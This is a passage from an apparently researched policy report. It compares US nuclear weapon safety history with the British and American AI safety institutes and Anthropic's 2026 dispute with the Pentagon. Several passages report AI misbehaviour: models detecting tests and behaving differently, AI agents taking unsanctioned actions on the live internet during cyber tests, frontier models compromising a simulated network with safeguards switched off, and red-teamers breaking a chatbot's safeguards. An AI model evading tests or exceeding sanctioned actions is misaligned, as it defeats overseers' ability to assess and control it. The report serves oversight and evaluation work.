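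The main device was an electromechanical lock in the weapon that kept it from working until someone entered a preset number. Some bombs that couldn't easily take this lock would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Troops would keep the plugs for these bombs and for several short-range weapons in safes that could destroy their contents. Any level of command could hold the numbers, from a distant headquarters to the American officer guarding the weapon. Holding them at a higher level gave the president more control but made the weapon more dependent on communications.

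Wiesner set out five programmes. The smallest would cover Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. It would cost $2.9 million and take until June 1963. The largest would cover every weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American forces and of aircraft carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Wiesner concluded that the cost was small enough for Kennedy to decide purely on policy grounds. Eight days later, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, Kennedy chose the largest programme and ordered urgent research on better locks.

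### Military objections and weak use of the lock

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Joint Committee in September 1962 that the locks were useful in certain places. But he opposed rushing them onto weapons that only Americans could reach. If a nuclear strike destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications, American troops might be unable to fire their weapons.

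This was a reasonable objection. On its tour, the committee had found a base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Holifield shared some of Lemnitzer's concern. The committee had helped start the programme but would have accepted a smaller one. Holifield said it had wanted protection against seizure and sabotage, and that Kennedy had gone further than it expected by including weapons on American ships.

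Lemnitzer also said that any agency gets a lot of free advice from people who have no responsibility. He said he welcomed suggestions from responsible outsiders, and that the committee had knowledge of nuclear weapons and a legal duty. He might have been less receptive to an adviser without either.

In March 1963 the government gave the programme top priority, as the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records. The programme moved more slowly outside Europe. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the main American land-based missile until after a feasibility study. In 1990 the crew of a missile submarine could still physically launch its missiles without a code from outside, although they were not allowed to without outside authority.

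A lock also offers little protection if the people guarding the weapon hold the code. Wiesner told Kennedy that commanders could release the numbers to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the earlier control arrangements. A weapon that has codes isn't necessarily locked, either. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls an alert in a Montana launch centre during Nixon's presidency, when he and his crewmate took the launch keys and authentication codes from their safe. Authentication codes let a crew check that an order is genuine, but they don't stop a crew that decides to fire without an order.

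The early equipment also caused trouble in Europe, especially its batteries. Sandia sent engineers to work beside the troops and report problems to the designers, which eased some of the resentment. Some officers still saw the lock as unreliable hardware that civilians had forced on them. Stevens recalls serving and retired military men accosting him about it.

### Sandia's campaign against accidents

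Accidents showed that the risk of an accidental explosion remained. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that a single switch had prevented a full nuclear explosion. Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs safer, but these two hadn't yet received it. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium.

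In 1968 the Pentagon required that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. By 1972 Sandia had a design to meet these limits, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. A barrier surrounds the electrical parts needed for detonation, and power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes only when an operator sends a specific coded signal, and the other only when it detects the motion of the weapon's normal flight. The weapon also can't detonate without a weak link inside the barrier, such as a capacitor. The weak link fails at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire should disable the weapon before the switches fail.

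Tests gave engineers confidence that a strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two links fail independently, the probability that both fail is below

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The switches' independence matters as much as their quality. If the same fire could defeat both in the same way, the real risk might be close to one in a thousand.

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973. After reading the accident reports, he required all new weapons to use this design and began pressing for changes to the old ones. Some Sandia managers objected that modifying old weapons would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace them anyway, and that the work would take money from research.

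In April 1974 Peurifoy and his vice-president, Glenn Fowler, took the problem to General Ernest Graves at the Atomic Energy Commission, who did nothing. That autumn, Fowler sent Graves a letter recommending that the government modify or retire many of the weapons carried by aircraft. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reprints the letter. According to Peurifoy, the letter caused an uproar in Washington because officials could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the danger. It offended officials including Cotter, who had promoted the coded lock when he worked at Sandia.

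Starting in 1975, another Sandia engineer, Stan Spray, showed visitors circuit boards he had burned in tests. Heat could turn a board's insulating material into a conductor, so current might flow where designers had meant to block it. By Stevens's estimate, more than 5,000 people from outside Sandia had seen these briefings by 1990. Peurifoy and Stevens also refused to approve new weapons that lacked the safety system.

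Their refusals worked better than the briefings. The first weapon with the system entered service in 1977, but the government didn't start modifying older ones until 1984, eleven years after engineers had identified the means. It funded new weapons first and left the old ones in service unmodified because officials expected the new ones to replace them.

In 1988 Peurifoy helped recruit Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, to lead an Energy Department review. Moe's group warned that attention to safety had waned. In 1989 Peurifoy received a poor performance rating, but he also met for half an hour with Senator John Glenn, who was visiting Sandia. Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary, James Watkins, who promised to raise it with the defense secretary, Dick Cheney.

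In spring 1990 the Washington Post published articles on the problem, with Peurifoy as a key source. That May, Energy Department officials told senators that all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut that claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). In June, Cheney removed the SRAM-A, a short-range missile with a nuclear warhead, from bombers on alert.

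### The Drell panel

The House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, also asked for an independent review. The review panel consisted of Drell, Foster (the Livermore scientist who had worked on the coded lock) and the physicist Charles Townes. All three had government experience. The energy secretary promised full cooperation and named a senior official as their contact. They received formal briefings, visited a submarine base and a bomber base, and wrote a classified section on individual weapons. The House committee published their unclassified findings in December as *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

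The panel had new evidence because, in the previous three years, faster computers had let scientists simulate accidental detonations in three dimensions instead of two. The simulations showed that the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater for some warheads than designers had believed. Only 52% of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system, and only a quarter had insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely than ordinary explosive to detonate in a fire or crash. If ordinary explosive detonated, it could scatter plutonium over about 100 square kilometres even without a nuclear explosion.

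The SRAM-A had worried people since 1974. A fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, might spread plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The panel thought taking the missile off alert wasn't enough, because crews might hurry to load the reserve missiles in a crisis. It was more satisfied with how the government had handled nuclear artillery shells, quickly modifying them to remove a serious hazard.

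The hardest case was the W88 warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. The warheads used conventional explosive and stood in a ring around a rocket motor whose fuel could also detonate. The Navy loaded its missiles with the warheads already attached, so an accident during loading might set off the motor and then the warheads. Officials had accepted this design in 1983 to preserve the missile's range. Insensitive explosive would have meant slightly weaker warheads, about 10% less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. Safer fuel in that motor would have reduced the range by less than 4%.

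The panel asked the government to review whether to redesign the W88 while a plant shutdown had interrupted production. It didn't demand a redesign because it lacked the data to judge whether one was worth the cost and delay. The W88 stayed in the arsenal with its conventional explosive.

Drell and colleagues also wanted to change who judged safety. Officers from the service that would use a weapon chaired the existing review groups, and most members reported to that service. Stevens adds that Sandia's representative in the system safety studies had no vote and was usually the only technically trained person present. Drell's panel proposed "red teams" of independent experts who would look for flaws and could take unresolved disputes to the secretaries of defense and energy. In any dispute, those who claimed a weapon was safe would have to prove it. Hastings-Woodhouse applies the same principle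 to AI by requiring a safety case before each major step.

In September 1991 Cheney ordered the armed forces to eliminate their ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including artillery shells. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a mid-1990s review by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, concluded that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, in large part by retiring weapons. The panel can't take credit for all of this, because the end of the Cold War had made many weapons unnecessary.

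A British minister told Parliament in June 1991 that all three members of the panel had testified that the American stockpile was safe (Hansard, 1991). No American nuclear weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, even before these safety devices existed. Nobody can point to a disaster that the devices prevented, so the evidence for their value comes from engineering tests and near misses.

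### Why the lock spread faster than the accident protection

Kennedy ordered the locks less than four years after Iklé's study. Almost half the stockpile still lacked Sandia's protection against accidents eighteen years after Sandia designed it. Both campaigns had a working device and advocates with access to secrets, so these can't explain the difference in speed.

Money and authority explain much of the difference. The lock programme had its own funding, a president who wanted it and a congressional committee that had taken up the idea. Peurifoy was asking the armed services to spend money on old weapons when they wanted new ones, and Sandia couldn't order them to. After Glenn became involved in 1989, the SRAM-A came off alert in little more than a year. Better relations with Moscow probably helped, since losing some readiness now mattered less, and it's hard to separate that effect from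 Glenn's.

Everyone who influenced the weapons' safety had some access to secret information from the start. Agnew and Peurifoy worked in the weapons laboratories, and the Joint Committee had a right to information under the 1954 Act. A university physicist without a clearance could have called for safer bombs but couldn't have identified the fault in a particular warhead. Outside advisers to a secret AI project would also need clearances, or a legislature with a right to the information.

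Advisers to an AI project might also lack a ready device to recommend. Ordinary computer security can do some of what the lock does, by restricting who may copy a model or start a training run. But preventing a model from doing harm that nobody ordered is more like preventing an accidental detonation, and AI researchers have no equivalent of a strong link. Sandia's engineers could burn and crush a strong link until they understood how it failed, whereas an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

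Even a proven safety device can go unused. The B61-5, the first bomb with Sandia's new safety system, was deployed in Europe on ageing F-4 aircraft that couldn't send the coded signal in flight. The ground crew could have sent it late in mission preparations, but the Air Force chose to bypass the switch when it loaded the bomb. Aircraft therefore stood on peacetime alert with one of the two main protections disabled. Stevens objected and got the issue to more senior managers, though he suspected it hadn't gone high enough. He also knew of no procedure for checking whether the armed services installed safety modifications on time.

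## Bringing safety researchers into the British and American AI institutes

The Sandia engineers who made nuclear weapons safer already worked for the weapons programme. By contrast, when the British government decided in 2023 that it needed people who could find dangers in AI models, it employed almost none and had to recruit them from companies, universities and non-profits. The institute it built is now the best-funded of its kind. The United States set up a similar institute at the same time, with about a tenth of the money and much less political protection.

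### From building models to testing them

The British programme began in April 2023, when the government promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to develop "safe and reliable" rivals to ChatGPT and give Britain a "sovereign" capability, according to Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023). Within two months the priority had become safety research.

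In May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and surprised them by asking about the risks of AI, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June he made Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the Financial Times that spring about a race to "God-like AI". He was to concentrate on safety research before an international summit in November, according to the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, an arrangement copied from Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce.

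That June, the former party leaders Tony Blair and William Hague called for something similar, a national laboratory to test AI, according to The Independent's *UK should set up 'national lab' to become world leader in AI*. Their advice came too late to explain the taskforce, which already had its money and chair. Nobody can say how much of the change was due to Hogarth and how much to Sunak, who was already worried. But Hogarth arrived when the programme had a budget and hardly any technical staff, so there was little existing work to abandon when its purpose changed.

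The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, said the second renaming reflected a more focused remit. He was then the institute's director and had previously been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described his appointment as a further move towards national security. The institute still studies alignment, though, and whether people could control a misaligned system. It also remained in place when Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in 2024.

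### Hiring outside the ordinary rules

When Hogarth started, the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) counted more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI on its team. Its recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and non-profits such as Redwood Research. Yarin Gal became research director and kept his post at Oxford. The founders of another non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, joined on secondment, remaining employed by their own organization. The taskforce also recruited Ollie Ilott, a senior Downing Street official who knew how to get things done in government. Its advisory board included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano and the head of GCHQ.

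In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth that he might never hire someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led the Google DeepMind safety team that worked on AGI. Irving joined about six months later. By then the institute had hired 23 technical researchers, according to Hogarth (2024) in *AI Safety Institute*. It had more than 30 by May 2024, when the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced an office in San Francisco. The institute now has over 100 technical staff.

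Civil service posts normally go to the winner of an open competition, which is slow. AI companies often take a week from application to first day. In 2024 the institute asked the civil service regulator, the Civil Service Commission, for help. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what they agreed. Under "class approvals", the institute could appoint a limited number of people without open competition if the roles and interviews met set conditions. The commission monitored these appointments and then allowed more. It has since offered the same arrangement to other public bodies.

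The institute found a similar way around the pay scales. Its base salaries follow the civil service's central bands, as The Stack noted, but it adds a large allowance for technical skill. AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job advert, lists these rates:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
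| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance therefore adds between 63% and 101% to the base salary, which is generous for a government but small for the AI industry. Many of the staff gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Hogarth had to sell his holdings in companies that build foundation models, including an early stake in Anthropic. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a value of $900 billion.

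Britain offered researchers other things instead, including access to unreleased models, a direct line to the prime minister's office and freedom from product deadlines. It could also hire foreigners, such as Xander Davies, an American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. The advert invites applicants of any nationality and requires only a basic security check for most posts, though the institute strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check.

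The institute's funding also grew. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025 and that the institute spends about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

This record is good evidence that safety researchers will work for a state, but weaker evidence that they would join a national AI project. The institute tests models built by others and publishes much of its work, so a researcher who objects to racing for AGI can join it with a clear conscience.

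### Access to the companies' models

In June 2023 Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, before anyone had agreed what that meant. According to TIME, the government asked for the models' weights in the negotiations that followed, and the companies refused, partly because other governments would then want them too. Officials soon realized that they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface, and dropped the request.

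But the chat interface ran on the companies' own computers. If staff there could watch the tests, they might train a model to hide unsafe behaviour during testing. The companies therefore agreed not to log the institute's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves.

At the November 2023 summit, nine companies agreed to let governments test new models before and after release. By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release, and by the end of that year it had tested more than 30. In April 2026 it was the only government organization outside the United States with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly.

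All this access is voluntary, and the institute has no regulatory power. The Indian Express reports that the institute's researchers aren't told how companies train their best models, but the institute says on its website that some companies give it privileged access to their development approaches. Companies may differ in what they share, and any of them can withdraw access.

TIME wrote in early 2025 that the institute had yet to prove its tests made AI safer. More evidence has emerged since, though most of it comes from the institute itself. Davies's team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and he said companies fix the problems his team reports. Beaumont wrote that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. But fixing a safeguard costs a company much less than delaying a model, and the institute's influence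 over delays is harder to see.

The institute also received £5.6 million from OpenAI, a company it tests, for its £27 million alignment research fund, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund pays for about 60 outside projects, not the institute's own testers, but the money gives the institute another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

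### The network test of December 2026

The institute's most recent major test shows what a government team can now do. On 1 December 2026 it published the results of testing on Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for a fictional company doing sensitive research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organizations on cyber security, helped review the design.

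The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitored each computer for attacks. Unlike in earlier tests, its designers hadn't planted a way in. Each AI model started on an attacker's computer with no login for the network. It had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research section's administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows systems there.

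Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

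Progress had been very fast. According to the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's easier simulated network, earlier in 2026, and succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

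The result has important limits. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The institute had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The test is therefore better evidence of what these models can do inside a company's network than of whether they can get into it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organization, but he told British organizations to reassess their risks.

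His agency had helped review the network's security and published its advice alongside the results. An outside laboratory could have run a similar simulation but would have found it harder to turn the result into official advice so quickly. A national AI project could use such a test before giving a new model wider access to the project's computers.

Testers can also cause accidents. The unsanctioned actions in the institute's own cyber tests happened on the live internet, in ten of the 122 runs of a challenge on 28 July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. The institute ran Zero Energy without internet access.

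### The American institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute's first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser. In April 2024 the department appointed Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. He had run OpenAI's language-model alignment team and sat on the British taskforce's board. The institute had about $10 million, and TIME reported that its offices in Maryland and Colorado were mouldy.

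The American institute still got access to important models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, and by the end of the year it had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with the British institute before their release. In October 2024, President Biden told it to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations.

But no statute protected the institute, so the next administration could change its purpose without asking Congress. Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. That month, news organizations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of probationary employees. Recent recruits are usually on probation, so a year-old institute was especially exposed. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained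 that others had used national security as a pretext for regulation. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to be industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing.

The work continued under the new name. In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. CAISI's budget for 2026 is still about $10 million. The British institute's £66 million is nearly nine times as much, about $88 million at the exchange rate The Indian Express used. The $84 million a year that Fist and colleagues recommended for CAISI would nearly match the British figure.

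The US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would give CAISI a basis in statute, so a later administration couldn't simply abolish it. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the bill on 26 February, and it went to the Commerce Committee. NIST would have to set up the centre within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The bill would also raise the number of critical technical experts NIST can hire under a special authority from 15 to 30 and extend that authority to the end of 2035. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

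The legal protection would be narrow. CAISI's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI, with no new enforcement power. The bill lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats among the centre's concerns but doesn't mention alignment. Only CAISI and the company could see confidential information the company had volunteered, though the centre could share anonymized summaries. This would encourage companies to be frank but could prevent CAISI from giving another agency a detailed warning about a particular model.

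### Other ways into the US government

Two private fellowships pay researchers to work in government without becoming permanent federal employees. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, usually for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, supports fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. A fellow in Congress can't command an agency but can help a committee ask better questions. If Congress gave a committee the right to information about a national AI project, as it gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, that committee would need staff who could understand it.

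The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow people from universities, state governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profits. An assignment can last two years, with an extension of up to two more. The person can remain on the home institution's payroll, and the agency can reimburse all, some or none of the cost. A university could lend a professor to CAISI this way, but companies such as OpenAI aren't eligible to lend staff.

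Company staff and investors can instead become special government employees, whom an agency expects to need for no more than 130 days in a year. David Sacks served as Trump's AI adviser on these terms. The arrangement suits people who give occasional advice, but 130 days is too short for someone who has to supervise a long training run.

An agency can also contract an outside organization to run tests. The British taskforce worked in a similar way with ARC Evals, now called METR, and the security firm Trail of Bits while building its own team. The testers keep their existing salaries and colleagues. But the agency still needs some experts of its own to decide which tests to buy and to notice when a test is poor.

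Pay is perhaps a smaller obstacle to joining the government than it looks. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at about $195,000 in 2025, roughly what the British institute pays its top technical staff below the senior leaders. The main British advantages were quicker hiring, a larger budget and the ability to pay younger recruits well above their civil service grade. American companies also pay more than British ones, so the same government salary is a bigger pay cut in San Francisco than in London.

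Conflict-of-interest law is a more serious problem. Federal employees, including special government employees, generally may not work on a matter that would affect their own finances unless they sell the asset that creates the conflict or get a waiver. For an AI researcher, that asset may be shares in a former employer that make up most of the family's wealth. Regular employees who must sell can often postpone the capital gains tax, but special government employees can't. The conflict rule is still worth having, because an evaluator who owns shares in one developer has a reason to be lenient with it or hard on its rivals.

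A security clearance takes time, and with rare exceptions only citizens can get one. These limits matter more in a secret project than at CAISI, which can do much of its work unclassified. Political turnover affects all recruits. A researcher who leaves a company for a two-year post has to believe that the post and its purpose will last that long, and the events of 2025 gave American researchers good reason to doubt it.

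Plenty of people seem to be interested, at least in policy work. IAPS (2025) chose 29 people from more than 5,600 applicants for its AI policy fellowship. But many of the applicants probably weren't experienced alignment researchers, and fellows don't necessarily go on to work in government.

### The argument over donor-funded fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was using Horizon to pay for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has long made preventing AI catastrophe a priority. Critics told Politico that the fellows drew lawmakers' attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such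 as discrimination. They also thought the policies this network favoured, such as licences for advanced models, would protect the leading AI companies from competition.

Christiano faced similar suspicion at NIST. VentureBeat reported in March 2024, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over his expected appointment because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

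Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, that host offices choose their fellows and direct their work, and that donors have no say in either. This is a good answer to the charge that a foundation gives fellows instructions, but it is less convincing about selection. A fellowship chooses which candidates host offices see, and people who share its funders' concerns are more likely to apply. An office with no other AI expert might then mistake one school's assumptions for neutral technical advice.

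An office that refused all outside fellows would still hear from lobbyists, though, and would be less able to check what they told it. Politico later reported that Google, Microsoft and other AI companies were also helping to fund another group of AI fellows in Congress, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. To learn how much fellows changed, someone would have to compare offices that had them with similar offices that didn't, rather than just count the fellows.

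The Senate bill proposes disclosure instead of a ban. Before doing AI work for an agency under the Act, anyone who isn't a federal employee, including fellows and contractors, would have to certify that they won't perform "inherently governmental functions", which the law reserves for officials. The agency head would also sign the certification. Each year the agency's inspector general would audit how many such people the agency used, what they did and who paid them, and the agency head would send the findings to Congress. These rules would help reduce suspicion of hidden sponsors, but they wouldn't apply to congressional offices, where much of the controversy began.

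### What a national project could borrow

A national AI project could copy Britain's hiring exceptions and technical allowances fairly easily, if Congress or the civil service authorities allowed them. It could appoint respected researchers to senior posts early, since such appointments helped the British institute attract others. It could also require staff to sell their shares in AI companies, and perhaps compensate them for the tax on the sale. Secondments from universities and non-profits would work for citizens with security clearances.

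Donor-funded fellows would suit a national AI project less well. Deciding whether a training run may continue is very likely an inherently governmental function, so under rules like those in the Senate bill, a fellow could analyse a safety case but not vote on it. To give outside researchers authority, the project would have to employ them itself. Letting a private foundation pay people inside a secret military programme would also invite the strongest accusations of donor influence.

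Openness would be the hardest feature of the British institute to keep in a classified project. Such a project probably couldn't recruit from every country or let its research director keep a university laboratory, and its staff might publish little. Joining it would be a much greater sacrifice for researchers who had accepted low pay because they could still take part in their field.

The project would have the model's weights, so its evaluators wouldn't depend on a company's goodwill as British evaluators do. But they would depend on the project's own managers, who might want to see the tests in advance or rush them. As in the old compromise with the companies, evaluators could keep their tests hidden from the team training the model. They could also report to someone outside that team.

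## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over conditions of use

The British institute can test a company's model only if the company agrees. A supplier can also try to restrict how a government uses a model it has bought. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of War, which responded in February 2026 by trying to end the company's federal and defence business. The two were still in court nine months later.

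### From a contract to an ultimatum

Most of the established facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its users had a version called Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than the commercial product. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human oversight.

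In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording in polite emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. But in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard term for the department's AI contracts, and Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

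Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with the department. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

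At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. Michael wrote the four-page justification the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on Tuesday, 3 March. On Wednesday Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating.

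### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had issued the two designations under different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. On 26 March, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and one of the designations. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances against interference with military purchasing during a war.

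The final rulings also went in opposite directions, partly because the laws define a supply chain risk differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered besides sabotage and malicious changes | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September (2–1) |

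Lin held that the first law was about hostile actors, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms wasn't one. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

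Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of the second law when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He found no violation of free speech, because the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused its terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive conduct, because the words around it describe such conduct. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked.

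Lin's account of the motive explains more of what happened. A contract dispute doesn't explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth forbade contractors to deal with Anthropic on civilian work. But Katsas was judging only the removal of Claude from the department's own supply chain, and a refused contract is a plausible reason for that.

The department may therefore remove Claude and stop contractors using it in defence work, but other agencies can still buy it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department hadn't waited for this ruling. After Lin's decision, Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported. By 11 September, the department was ready to move all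 its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

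### Who should decide how the military uses AI

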